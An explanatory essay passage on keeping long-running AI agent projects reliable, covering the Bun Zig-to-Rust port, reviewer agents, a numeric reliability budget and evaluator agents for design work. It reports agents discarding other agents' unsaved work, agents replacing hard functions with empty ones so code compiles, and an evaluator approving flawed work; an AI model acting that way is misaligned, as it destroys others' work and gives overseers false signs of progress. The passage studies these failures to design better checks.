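5. Agents then worked through the failing tests. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

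The reviewers were also copies of Claude. Sumner explains that each received only the proposed change, without the author's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. One noticed that the code would free the same memory twice, even though it compiled cleanly. In Song's small study, a fresh session alone hardly helped a model find its own errors, so the instructions may have mattered as much as the separate context. Sumner doesn't report how many errors the reviewers missed.

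Two minutes into the full run, agents sharing one folder began using commands that set aside or discard unsaved changes, including other agents' work. Version control protects a project only if nobody can casually discard unsaved work. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents among four separate copies of the project.

Some agents, when told to make the code compile, replaced the difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner added a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the agents stopped doing this within a few hours. Changing the instructions was better than fixing each function by hand because it also prevented the same fault in files the agents hadn't reached yet.

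The port passed every test but still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line updated data inside a check that Rust removes from the released version of a program, so the code worked for the developers but failed in certain cases after release. The port also fixed 128 bugs that could be reproduced in the old version.

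People focused on places where one decision affected a lot of code. Sumner read the guide, watched the agents' output for most of the 11 days and compared parts of the old and new code side by side. Before merging, he also checked that the tests were really running and that none had been skipped.

Both accounts are self-reports by Anthropic employees about Anthropic's models, and neither project included a comparison run without the tests, reviewers or fresh contexts. The projects show that combining these can work, but not how much each contributed. Outsiders can check some of the claims. Carlini published the compiler's code, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which confirms that the port is in everyday use.

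The tasks were also unusually well suited to this approach, since few projects begin with a million checks or a finished program to compare against. Speed helped as well. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that rewrites usually overrun because people keep adding features to the old program in the meantime, and this one took only 11 days, which left little time for that.

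### A reliability budget

The effect of checking on a long job is easy to estimate. Suppose that a job has 500 steps, that each has a 0.5% chance of error, and that a single uncorrected error ruins the result. Without any checks, the chance of success is

$$0.995^{500} \approx 8\%.$$

Now add a check after every step that catches 95% of errors, and suppose that the agent redoes each step it catches correctly. Only one step in 4,000 now leaves an error behind, so the chance of success becomes

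$$(1 - 0.005 \times 0.05)^{500} \approx 88\%.$$

To reach a 99% chance of success, the check would have to catch 99.6% of errors. Tests that catch 90% of errors and a reviewer who catches half of the rest would together catch 95%. But if the reviewer misses every error the tests miss, the two together still catch only 90%, and the chance of success is only 78%.

Real checks also reject good work, find errors late and sometimes can't undo them. The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the check that catches 95%:

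| Assumption | Chance of success | Average number of steps carried out |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 8% | 500 |
| Check catches 95% of errors at once | 88% | 502 |
| Check also rejects 5% of correct steps, and the agent redoes them safely | 88% | 527 |
| As above, but 1% of those needless repairs leave an undetected error | 69% | 527 |
| Check finds errors 50 steps late, and the agent goes back and redoes everything since | 88% | About 620 |
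| 100 of the steps are irreversible, and the check comes after them | 55% | 502 |

False alarms matter little as long as redoing a step does no harm. But in this example, 25 of the 27 rejections are false alarms, so the agent mostly repairs steps that were already right, and even a small chance of spoiling them matters. GPT-4 had this trouble when it reconsidered its answers to maths problems. Repeating a step from a saved version is arguably safer than asking the agent to repair it, because the old version is still there if the new attempt is worse.

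If an agent can return to a saved version, detecting an error late wastes time but doesn't reduce accuracy. Each rollback discards 50 steps, most of which may have been fine in themselves. Without a saved version, the agent would have to find every later step that relied on the error, with the error still in its context.

The extreme case is a single check at the end. If it rejects 95% of bad results, the agent would need about eight complete runs, or some 3,900 steps, to get one accepted. Of the accepted results, 36% would still be wrong, because bad runs are much more common than good ones. The real figure would probably be somewhat lower, since a run with several errors is easier to reject than a run with one. Small commits with a test after each one avoid most of this wasted work.

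Irreversible steps, such as making payments, sending emails or deleting records, need the check before they run. If the same check came before those 100 steps, the chance of success would return to 88%. This is also a good time to ask for a person's approval, though someone approving 100 actions in a row may stop reading them carefully.

Retries need a limit too. Suppose a step is beyond the model's ability, so every attempt is wrong. A check that misses 5% of errors would accept one of the first three attempts 14% of the time, and one of the first 14 more than half the time. With unlimited retries, a wrong answer is certain to pass eventually. A harness that stops after three failures and asks for help avoids this, and also avoids paying for an agent to repeat itself. In the worst o3-mini run of *Vending-Bench*, the software sent the same reminder hundreds of times, when a person could have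 seen the problem after three.

These sums simplify as much as the compounding formula does, so they are better for comparing designs than for predicting whether a particular project will succeed.

### When there is no test to run

A long essay or a business strategy has no equivalent of GCC to test it against. According to besthub.dev's *How Effective Harnesses Keep Long‑Running AI Agents Productive*, Anthropic's early harness still had to be extended to areas such as scientific research and financial modelling. Instead of a test, a separate agent usually applies a written standard.

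The Anthropic engineer tried this with web design. Asking whether a page was beautiful gave inconsistent answers, so the engineer wrote four criteria: overall design quality, originality, craft and ease of use. The engineer gave the first two the most weight because Claude's pages were usually competent but bland, and gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores to bring its judgement closer to the engineer's own. The evaluator then opened each page in a browser, tried it out, scored it and wrote a critique for the agent that had built it. A run lasted 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours.

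Scores generally rose and then levelled off. The engineer still sometimes preferred a version from the middle of the run to the last one, so it is worth saving every version. A phrase in the criteria about museum quality made the designs look more alike. This resembles Yi and colleagues' result that a loop converges on whatever its verifier steers it towards, except that here the direction was partly an accident of wording. Even the first drafts were better than those from a prompt without criteria, so some of the benefit came from clearer instructions rather than selection.

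The evaluator also needed supervision. At first it would find a real problem, decide it wasn't serious and approve the work anyway. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. Human judgement was still the standard, but checking the evaluator took the engineer much less time than reviewing every draft.

Another approach is to break a vague goal into many small ones before the work begins. When the same engineer had agents build a program for making video games, the builder and the evaluator first agreed in writing on what "done" would mean for each part. One part, which included the level editor, had 27 criteria. A single agent produced a game whose characters didn't respond to the controls, while the full harness produced a playable one at more than 20 times the cost. Each setup was run only once, so the comparison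 illustrates the method but doesn't measure the gain. In a later project, a music program, the evaluator noticed that the recording button did nothing, but it couldn't hear the music, so its feedback on the sound was much less useful.

Long prose can borrow from both approaches. In the bridge report, an agent could check the number of damaged supports, the date of the inspection and the rule about lorries against the engineer's original. Version control would automatically show an editor every line that changed, including those that nobody asked the model to touch. The lower scores of the tool-using models on DELEGATE-52 suggest that file tools alone don't provide this protection. A human reader with a written standard still has to judge whether the report is persuasive and puts the emphasis in the right place. A person can judge an outline in minutes, before the agent has written thirty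 pages that depend on it.

The same reasoning applies to how detailed a plan should be. The Anthropic engineer told the planning agent to describe what the product should do and leave most technical choices open, because an early mistake in those choices would have spread into everything built on them.

Strategy is harder still because the result may take months to arrive and has many causes. Intermediate measures, such as daily sales or remaining cash, can show that something is wrong but not what to do instead. A second agent isn't a dependable safeguard either. Futurism describes a real trial in which one agent ran a vending kiosk in a newspaper's offices and another acted as its chief executive. The business started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, purchases that led to its financial ruin. An operator can require a person's approval for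 any purchase above $100 without knowing the best strategy for a kiosk.
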